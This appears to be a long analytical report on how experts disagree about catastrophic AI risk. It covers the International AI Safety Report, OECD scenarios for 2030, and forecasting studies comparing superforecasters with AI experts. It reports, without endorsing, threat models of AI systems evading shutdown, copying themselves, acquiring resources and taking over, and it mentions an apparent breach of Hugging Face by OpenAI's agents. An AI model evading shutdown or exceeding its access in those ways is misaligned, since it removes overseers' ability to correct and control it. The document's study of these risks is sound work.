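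On biological weapons, the writers had many test results but little evidence about the risk itself. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab procedures. Troubleshooting is only part of making a weapon, and some experts argue that novices would struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex work by hand. Others argue that AI makes the task somewhat easier than the internet alone does. Both claims could be true, as with the UK's two sentences about loss of control.

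Uplift studies address the question more directly. Researchers give one group access to an AI model and another only the internet, then compare how well they do at a related task. Earlier studies had small samples and found no effect or small effects, mostly not statistically significant. A more recent study, using models without the relevant safeguards, found that AI helped substantially with tasks that stand in for acquiring a bioweapon. The report's source for this study is the same Anthropic document it cites for the release of Claude Opus 4, so the strongest result comes from a developer, though the text doesn't mention this. Independent researchers have trouble checking such results because the most realistic experiments could break national security laws or treaties, and some of the relevant data are classified.

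In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. A company can reasonably act on that basis. But the developers' statement, like GO-Science's in 2023, is about missing evidence, and a minister can't use it to judge how likely an attack is.

The 2026 edition describes disagreement most clearly on whether AI will dramatically speed up AI research, a question with hardly any data. It cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, developers would make as much progress in two years as they had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate short-run forecasts and are usually generalists. When asked to assume that AI systems already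 outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, forecasters raised their estimate to 18 per cent. This must refer to the superforecasters, since the experts had started at 20.

From these few lines, an official can learn who answered, what they were asked, how far apart the groups were and what would bring them closer. The lines could be written because somebody had defined the event and asked people about it. By then, researchers had also asked experts about AI catastrophe in surveys and a forecasting tournament, but the chapter on loss of control includes none of their figures.

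### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues present officials with an "evidence dilemma" rather than a probability. AI systems improve faster than evidence about their risks accumulates, and that evidence is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, AI may cause harm before it acts.

This is a good description of the problem, and people in both camps can accept it. But it doesn't say which mistake would be worse, and for that an official needs at least a rough probability. Suppose that a safeguard costs £1 billion and would prevent a loss of £200 billion if a catastrophe were otherwise going to happen. It is worth buying if

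*p* × 200 > 1

where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, so the threshold is 1 in 200, or 0.5 per cent. If the safeguard works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 1 per cent.

An expert who puts the probability of loss of control at 1 per cent and one who puts it at 50 per cent should both want to buy a safeguard that works, so the official doesn't have to decide between them, but an expert who puts it at 0.1 per cent should not want to buy it. The official therefore mostly needs to know whether the experts who call loss of control "implausible" mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and the chapter doesn't include that information.

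### Four scenarios for 2030

The writers' other substitute is a set of four scenarios that the OECD developed for how capable AI might be by 2030.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | How it could happen | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Larger models bring diminishing returns, or investment drops | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster after about 1960 |
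| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can use a computer and correct some of their own errors | Scaling still helps, but less, and investors hold back | Antibiotics, after the easy discoveries of the 1940s to 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Computing power and data keep growing, and new methods overcome current limits | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
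| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and work towards broad goals on their own | Major new methods, with AI contributing more and more to its own development | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD's four scenarios cover a wider range than GO-Science's five, from stagnation to human-level systems. Their causes are also specific enough for an official to check, for example by following investment or the supply of training data. Like GO-Science, the OECD gave no probabilities. It called all four scenarios plausible and reported little consensus on which is most likely. In the introduction, however, it said that most experts expect AI to continue to improve, which suggests that few expect the first scenario. A reader who saw only the four descriptions, all about the same length, might give each a one in four chance.

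The choice between the scenarios can depend on small differences in the evidence. The report cites a study in which AI systems had an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a person about 30 minutes. The length of tasks they could complete at that rate had been doubling about every seven months. Five months later, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gave a doubling time of four to seven months for certain software tasks. If task length starts at 30 minutes at the end of 2025 and doubles every seven months, it reaches about 58 hours, or seven working days, after four years. If it doubles every four months, it reaches 2,048 hours, or about a working year. Neither projection is reliable, since software is only one kind of work and trends can break, but the gap between them shows how much one new measurement could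 change an official's view of 2030.

The scenarios don't cover whether people stay in control of AI. One expert could expect progress to accelerate and still think loss of control implausible because monitoring will work, while another might fear it even if progress continues at its present rate. The scenarios therefore help only with judging what AI will be able to do, which is the first of the three conditions for losing control.

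### Updates between editions

In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they were publishing a short "Key Update" because a single yearly report could not keep up. This first update covered the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The second, in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. The Australian government's web page *Second key update* (2025), last revised in June 2026, still mentioned only these two.

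### Objections and replies

The balanced wording doesn't show how many experts hold each view. Two groups that each get half a sentence look equal in size, whether the split is nine to one or five to five. The writers could reply that they were assessing research, not holding a vote. That is a good reason to avoid a headline percentage, but it doesn't explain why the middle view disappeared between 2025 and 2026, since the report could have kept all three views without counting anyone.

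A sceptic might also question who wrote the text. The 2026 edition explains who nominates the advisory panel but not how the writers were chosen. Several writers work for organisations that focus on risks from advanced AI, such as Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The chair has argued publicly that the risk is serious. But the writers also include Kapoor, and the senior advisers include Narayanan and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Meta, IBM and the Mozilla Foundation were among the reviewers. The group is broad, but readers cannot judge its effect on the text while the comments remain unpublished.

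People also disagree about how much space extreme risks deserve. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, but the 2026 edition narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Loss of control now has about eight pages and jobs about five. An expert who thinks the main harms are already here would see this as a judgement about priorities. The report says that other bodies cover the broader harms, and that including a risk does not necessarily mean that it is likely or severe, or that governments should act on it. An expert more worried about extreme risks might complain that the report is too calm, since the executive summary's entry on loss of control doesn't mention extinction. The report can't easily satisfy both, but mentioning the disagreement in the summary would have helped with each.

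### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus, but it handled them differently in its first report, in July 2026. Its 40 members declared a "broad consensus" on the text, though none has to endorse every point. Maria Ressa, who chairs the panel with Bengio, said it had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). That rule favours statements few experts would dispute, such as that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions, over questions on which experts are split. The executive summary warns that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", without adding that some experts find this implausible.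 Officials who notice that the two reports broadly agree should also know that Bengio led both, and that two of the UN panel's members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

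## Superforecasters against domain experts: the 2022 existential risk tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to estimate the chance that AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers would kill a large part of humanity. About half were domain experts, meaning specialists in one of the risks, and the rest were superforecasters. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The organisers had hoped that months of discussion would bring the two groups' estimates closer, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high.

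### Recruitment and rules

The superforecasters had earned the name by forecasting such things as foreign election results and gold prices, and the organisers could reach them through the forum where they coordinate their work. Experts were harder to find. One recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can and often prioritise preventing human extinction. The economist Ezra Karger, lead author of the results, said in the podcast interview *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the organisers also wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks. About 500 people applied, and analysts used their publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert.

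The tournament ended up with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses the two totals, but the table in the same post includes 88 superforecasters' answers on AI, so there can't have been only 80.

Karger called the experts a "convenience sample", meaning people who were available and willing, and said they did not represent experts in general. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the tournament report that readers quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

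In the first of four stages, participants made forecasts alone. In the second, they joined teams of either superforecasters or experts, with all the fields mixed together in the expert teams, and could revise their answers. In the third, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. In the fourth, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage and wrote more than five million words. Everybody answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions on subjects such as AI spending and the future of democracy.

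### Paying for forecasts about 2100

The organisers gave cash prizes to participants whose teammates found their comments most useful. For short-run questions, they also set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, and calculated these with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to earn most by giving their honest probability. A common example charges a penalty of (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the forecast and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes that the true probability is *q* expects a penalty of

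*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

This is smallest when *p* = *q*, so honesty pays.

Paying forecasters a bonus for accuracy once the outcome is known does not work for extinction by 2100. Few people would think harder in 2022 for a bonus 78 years later, and nobody would be alive to receive it if humanity died out. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to such risks because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

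The organisers instead used reciprocal scoring. For each long-run question, participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The organisers could check those predictions as soon as the tournament ended, and rewarded the accurate ones. There is some evidence that this works. In a separate experiment, Karger and his colleagues divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups. The first had no financial incentive, the second earned money for accuracy, and the third earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the first. However, that experiment used questions that could be answered soon. On questions about 2100, reciprocal scoring rewards people for matching a group's forecast even if the whole group is wrong.

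The headline medians come from participants' own forecasts, which earned them no money. Hadshar describes the long-run forecasts as incentivised, but according to Karger, payment depended only on participants' predictions of what other people would forecast.

### What the two groups forecast

The organisers defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as AI reducing the population below 5,000. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that even the Black Death might not qualify as a catastrophe, because it killed about a fifth of the world's people over a few decades. A takeover without deaths, which Paul Christiano would count, falls outside both definitions.

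The table below shows the medians for AI. The ratio columns show the experts' figure divided by the superforecasters'. "AI experts" includes only the 29 or 30 AI specialists.

| By | Extinction: AI experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Ratio | Catastrophe: AI experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 | 5% | 0.73% | 7 |
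| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |

Superforecasters and experts differed 200-fold on the probability of extinction by 2030 but 8-fold on extinction by 2100, so an adviser can make the disagreement look larger or smaller by choosing the date. In percentage points, the gap grows over the same period, from 0.02 to 2.6. Karger said the report left the choice between ratios and percentage points to the reader. Ratios matter to an official who multiplies the probability by the expected damage, while percentage points matter more to a government that wants to keep a risk below some limit. If the limit for an AI catastrophe were 5 per cent, the superforecasters' median would be well below it and the experts' far above.

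Readers can easily confuse these figures with the medians for all causes combined, which come from experts in every field. For extinction, those medians were 6 per cent among experts and 1 per cent among superforecasters. For catastrophe, they were 20 per cent among experts and 9 per cent among superforecasters. Karger himself gave 6 and 1 per cent as the figures for AI when speaking from memory later in the interview.

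The medians also don't show how widely the AI experts disagreed. Hadshar reports separate figures for the fifth of each group that was best at predicting other people's answers. The median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24 per cent among the five AI experts in that fifth and 0.088 per cent among the 16 superforecasters. At least three AI experts were therefore below the median of 0.38 per cent for all superforecasters, so the two groups overlap. The tournament report's confidence intervals don't show this spread, because they describe uncertainty about where a group's median lies. An official who took them for the range of opinion would think each group agreed far more than it did.

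Superforecasters scored better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. Because superforecasters are a fairly small circle who often discuss forecasts with one another, their better score is not a strong reason to favour their lower risk figures.

Before and after the tournament, the institute also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 between the various risks, how they would assign 100 new researchers, and how they would spend $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that after the tournament the superforecasters gave nuclear weapons more of the $50 billion and put AI second. So although the two groups' estimates of the probability of extinction differed eightfold, they mostly agreed on which risk should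 get the most resources.

### Four months of argument

Before any discussion, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5 per cent. By the end, the medians were 3 and 0.38 per cent. The gap narrowed from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the ratio only fell from 12 to 8. Karger warned against reading much into the change, because the usual test of statistical significance treats forecasts as independent and the participants had been talking to each other for months. News about AI safety might also have reassured some of the experts.

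The change is harder to interpret because about 51 per cent of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Karger thought those who left would probably not have changed their minds much had they stayed.

The quality of the arguments is unclear. Karger, who read them as they came in, thought some exchanges were excellent and compared others to two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, wrote afterwards that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise, though he saw only a small fraction of the participants.

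Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when no result will prove them wrong. In support of this, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. The paper's abstract contains no similar finding about sceptics, who can also look for confirmation.

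### Why the experts were more worried

The two groups largely agreed on whether advanced AI would arrive. The median expert expected it by 2046 and the median superforecaster by 2060, with advanced AI defined by a long list of capabilities. The groups disagreed much more about its effects. The experts gave a 25 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2 to 3 per cent.

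In the written arguments, the less worried participants expected regulation to work and people to keep AI away from critical systems. They also thought killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places. The more worried participants thought that people would hand control to AI because it was so efficient, that AI systems might act to prevent shutdown, and that such a system might need to succeed only once.

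A survey after the tournament tested how much of the disagreement depended on timing. The superforecasters who replied had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 per cent, and raised it to 1 per cent when told to assume that AGI arrived by 2070. The AI experts went from 2 to 6 per cent. On the same assumption, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2200 at 3 per cent, and the experts put it at 7 per cent. The experts' estimate was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' at first, but only a little over twice as high when both groups assumed AGI by 2070 and the deadline was a century later. The survey defined extinction less carefully than the tournament had, and only 23 AI experts answered, but the results suggest that much of the disagreement is about when AI becomes dangerous.

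Selection may explain part of the rest. People who think AI could end humanity have good reason to study it for a living, so a panel of specialists will probably include more worried people than an equally informed group chosen at random. The experts' ties to effective altruism fit this explanation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with the main ideas in AI safety were the least concerned. This fits selection, because worried people read more about safety, but it fits equally well with the idea that learning about the subject makes people worried.

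The people who joined the tournament may also have been unrepresentative of their groups. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong and would rather do crosswords or read. If many others felt the same, superforecasters in general are even less worried than those in the tournament. Some of the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to spend about 50 hours forecasting them.

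Another explanation is that superforecasters rely more on base rates, or how often similar things have happened before. The groups agreed where good records exist. Both put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004 per cent, which also shows that the experts did not exaggerate every danger. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, so a forecaster who starts from the record will give a low probability of extinction from AI. McCluskey wrote that many superforecasters saw recent progress in AI as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Starting from the record is a sensible default, but it will fail if AI differs from earlier technologies in the ways the experts fear.

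Weak incentives could have made both groups careless. Even if somebody could score the extinction question, the reward for precision would be tiny. Under the squared penalty above, a forecaster who believes 0.38 per cent but reports 3 per cent adds (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007, to the expected penalty. If the maximum penalty were $1,000, that would be 69 cents. The superforecasters had the same incentives, so this doesn't explain why the experts' estimates were higher, but it is a reason to treat both medians as rough.

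The most worrying possibility is that people can't express very small probabilities reliably. The institute asked several hundred members of the public the same questions, and their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2 per cent, between the medians of the two expert groups. After it showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events, such as death by lightning (roughly 1 in 300,000), their median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

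Some respondents may only have meant "very unlikely". When the researchers removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest one left. When Karger gave the interview in 2024, nobody had tried this on the superforecasters or the experts. A member of the institute's staff, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts had settled views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. But even a much smaller effect could be larger than the gap between the two groups' estimates of 0.38 and 3 per cent.

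### The forecasts that could be checked

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared the participants' short-run forecasts with what had happened. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of 172 questions had known answers by then. The total of 172 probably counts each date in a question separately. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

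Both groups underestimated AI progress. The study covered four results: high scores on three benchmarks and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

| What AI systems achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
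| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were clearly less wrong than the superforecasters about AI, which is some reason to listen to them on how fast it will improve. But this comparison rests on four results from one fast-moving field, and a single cause could easily have made them all surprise everybody in the same direction. The experts also expected faster change than the superforecasters in climate technology, but in that field their optimism made them less accurate. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million.

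Neither group has a strong forecasting record. Individual participants did far better than members of the public but failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy on these questions by about one standard deviation, though even the median did not clearly beat the trend formula. The study can't show whether pooling forecasts this way also improves accuracy on extinction.

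The study found no connection between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risks, the relationship an official would most like to know about. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The short-run questions were unlikely to settle the disagreement about extinction, because people on both sides often expected the same things to happen in the next few years. As Morris explains in a post written with the institute, the outcomes then can't show who is right about 2100. Someone can predict a benchmark score perfectly and still be wrong about whether governments will regulate AI well. More answers will come in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent, but the result will mostly be evidence about timing.

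There is little reason to choose one group over the other. Superforecasters have a proven record, but on short-run questions, mostly about geopolitics. AI experts know the technology better and forecast its progress more accurately, but they may have entered the field because they were worried about it. Karger also warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates, since both could be too high or both too low.

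His advice was to try both numbers and see whether the decision changes. Matt Clancy did this in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the dangers, and found that much depended on which group's forecasts he used. The choice of group also matters for the hypothetical £1 billion safeguard described earlier, which was worth buying if the probability of the loss was above 0.5 per cent. The experts' 3 per cent is above that threshold, but the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is below it. The two groups' medians for catastrophe, 12 and 2.13 per cent, are both above it, so an official using those figures would not need to decide which group to believe.

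### Three ways to write the gap

An adviser who wanted one number could pool everybody's answers and take the median. The group medians are not enough to calculate it, but it must lie between 0.38 and 3 per cent. With 0.7 per cent as a stand-in, the briefing might read:

In 2022, the median estimate among forecasters and AI experts was a 0.7 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

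The combined figure of 0.7 per cent hides the disagreement between the two groups and how much the result depends on recruitment. Eighty-eight superforecasters and 29 AI experts answered the question. If those numbers had been reversed, the same opinions would have produced a higher figure. An official could easily mistake 0.7 per cent for a consensus, though few participants may have given that answer.

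The second version keeps the groups apart:

In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median among superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-run forecasts, was 0.38 per cent, about an eighth as high.

An official can now see that the answer depends on who is asked, and can test a decision against both numbers. But the wording doesn't explain the gap, and it suggests that the members of each group agreed, although some experts were less worried than the typical superforecaster. It may also lead the official to trust the superforecasters more, because it mentions their record but not the experts' better results on AI.

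The third takes more space:

In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. At least three of the 29 experts gave estimates below the superforecasters' median. The more worried participants doubted that people would keep control of advanced AI, while the less worried expected regulation to work and thought killing everyone would be very hard. On questions settled by 2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the experts did better on questions about AI. Accuracy on these questions was unrelated to views on long-run risk.

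This is the most useful of the three, but it still leaves out how the organisers found the experts and how unstable such small probabilities are. It also doesn't explain that the year it gives matters because participants made their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. According to Astral Codex Ten, the estimate for an AI catastrophe on the forecasting site Metaculus rose from 6 per cent in summer 2022, during the tournament, to 15 per cent by the time the institute released the results in 2023. The few participants whom the institute contacted again in May 2023 mostly kept their original views. An adviser with room for a fourth sentence could add that both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000, which may be closer to the decision the official has to make.

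## Two named camps in a structured debate

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and asked them to work out why. It called 11 "skeptics" and the other 11 "concerned". After eight weeks of argument, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 20 per cent. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) also includes a scored list of events that would change each camp's mind, which the medians from the 2022 tournament could not provide.

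In this project, an existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. This is much narrower than the tournament's definition of "catastrophe", which was the death of a tenth of humanity.

### Recruiting for disagreement

The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the 2022 tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. For the concerned camp, the organisers wanted people they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. They began with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, then looked more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew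 about AI.

In this format, known as adversarial collaboration, opponents have to show that they can describe each other's views fairly, and then agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with somebody from the other camp, usually with a moderator, in which they summarised each other's views and proposed cruxes. The rest of the debate took place on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, partly because the sceptics had extra reading on AI risk and three seminars with experts from DeepMind and elsewhere.

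| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians narrowed from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because six members of the concerned camp lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of those six attributed their change to governments and the public starting to take AI risk seriously after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, not to the sceptics' arguments. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, and the group's median rose while its mean fell.

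By the end, the most worried sceptic (2 per cent) and the least worried member of the concerned camp (2.4 per cent) were closer to each other than to their own camps' medians. An official who saw only the two medians could not tell this from them.

Adversarial collaborations usually change few minds outright. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of the scholars who had tried one reported a shift in beliefs, 24 per cent reported no shift, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

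### How to score a crux

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and had four questions forecast more carefully, over an hour. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then worked out what each person's estimate of catastrophe would have to be if the event did not happen.

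Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent. She sees a 35 per cent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and if it does, she will raise her estimate to 28 per cent. Her estimate if it doesn't, *x*, has to satisfy

0.35 × 0.28 + 0.65 × *x* = 0.20

so *x* is 15.7 per cent.

The "value of information" is how far Alice expects the answer to move her, with each possible move weighted by its probability. The organisers used a logarithmic scale, because they thought a change from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often matters more than one from 15 to 18. On this scale, the size of a move from *p* to *q* is

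*q* log₁₀(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₁₀((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

Alice's move up to 28 per cent scores 0.0080 and her move down to 15.7 per cent scores 0.0027, with a weighted average of 0.0045. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would score 0.217. The question about copying therefore gives her about 2 per cent of what she could possibly learn, which was enough to rank a question among the concerned camp's best.

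A second score, the "value of discrimination", measures how much closer the answer to a question would bring two people's estimates. In one real pair, Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2 per cent and Yael at 22.9 (both names are aliases), a gap of 22.7 points. The question was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off "in the wild". If the answer is yes, Yael's estimate rises to 30.5 per cent and Blake's hardly changes, so the gap grows to 30.3 points. If it is no, Yael's estimate falls to 19.4 per cent and the gap shrinks to 19.2 points.

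Blake put the probability of a yes at 15 per cent and Yael put it at 31.5 per cent. The organisers pooled these into 22 per cent using the geometric mean of odds. Weighting the two gaps by that pooled probability gives an average gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the organisers' logarithmic scale, the reduction was 5.35 per cent of the disagreement, or about 1.2 points, the best result for any question in the hour-long version.

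### The best cruxes

The table gives each camp's median answers for some of the highest-scoring questions. A question's score is how much a person would learn from it, as a share of the most they could learn. For comparison, the camps started with medians of 0.1 and 25 per cent.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Sceptics: score | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Concerned: score |
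|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 1.15% | 30% | 28% | 0.43% |
| Superforecasters see over a 90% chance that technology able to wipe out humanity will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.45% | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| METR or a similar body finds the three abilities above | 1% | 1% | 0.90% | 25% | 25% | 1.35% |
| At least three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 0% | 20% | 6% | 2.43% |
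| Two major powers are officially at war for a year or more | 2% | 0.2% | 0% | 11.5% | 40% | 2.04% |
| Experts agree on an in-principle solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 5% | 2% | 1.51% |

Each camp's best crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. That may be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes position has probably seen new evidence, but it doesn't tell an official what the evidence would be. Another question was whether alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems reliably pursue what people want, would lower their estimates. The answer would probably drive the camps further apart. Both camps thought it more likely that the researchers would not lower their estimates, which would make the concerned camp slightly more worried. Most sceptics would ignore the result either way.

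The METR question is more useful to a government because it is about what AI systems can do. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, one of its two versions did most to reduce disagreement. The disagreement would shrink mainly if the answer is no, because the concerned camp would then worry a little less. If the answer is yes, that camp's median would stay at 25 per cent, because some members would worry more about fast progress while others would be reassured that the tests had worked.

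Some popular topics scored zero with the median member of either camp. These included whether the US economy would grow by at least 4 per cent a year on average from 2023 to 2030, and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment. The concerned camp gave the testing requirement an 80 per cent chance and the sceptics gave it 10 per cent. An official should not conclude from the score that testing is useless, because participants were forecasting how worried they would be if such a law had passed, and alarming developments might be the reason it had passed.

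Even the best cruxes have low scores, partly for mathematical reasons. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't coherently assign more than a 10 per cent chance to later raising that estimate above 1 per cent, because that chance alone would put the current estimate above 0.1 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that if one question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

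The numbers are also fragile. With 11 people a side, the organisers could not reliably rank most of the questions. The concerned camp's median chance for the METR finding was 40 per cent in the ten-minute version and 25 per cent in the hour-long one. Its median risk was 37 per cent in one version of a question about AI killing large and growing numbers of people and 17 per cent in the other, so the deaths raised the camp's concern in one version and lowered it in the other.

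### Watching the cruxes in 2026

Officials can't yet get answers to most of the questions. Several, including those about superforecasters' opinions and average US growth, can't be settled before 2030. The METR question could resolve yes at any time, but it can't resolve no until the end of 2030, and a no would do the most to reduce the disagreement between the camps.

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report found that models could not yet reliably copy themselves. The later breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is also relevant, but it is not enough on its own, because a yes answer requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities. One sceptic, James, foresaw an argument about borderline cases and warned that models might meet the conditions in a "Yes, but only barely" form.

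Paul Christiano is one of the five alignment researchers in the other question, which requires three of them to have halved their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe. He recently warned of a "high risk" of takeover, which does not suggest that he has halved his estimate, though takeover and existential catastrophe are different events.

### Agreement over a thousand years

Both camps expected powerful AI, which they defined as AI better than people at over 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of thinking. The median sceptic gave it a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88 per cent. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median sceptic expected this in 2450 and the median concerned participant in 2045. Sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need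 people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
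| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

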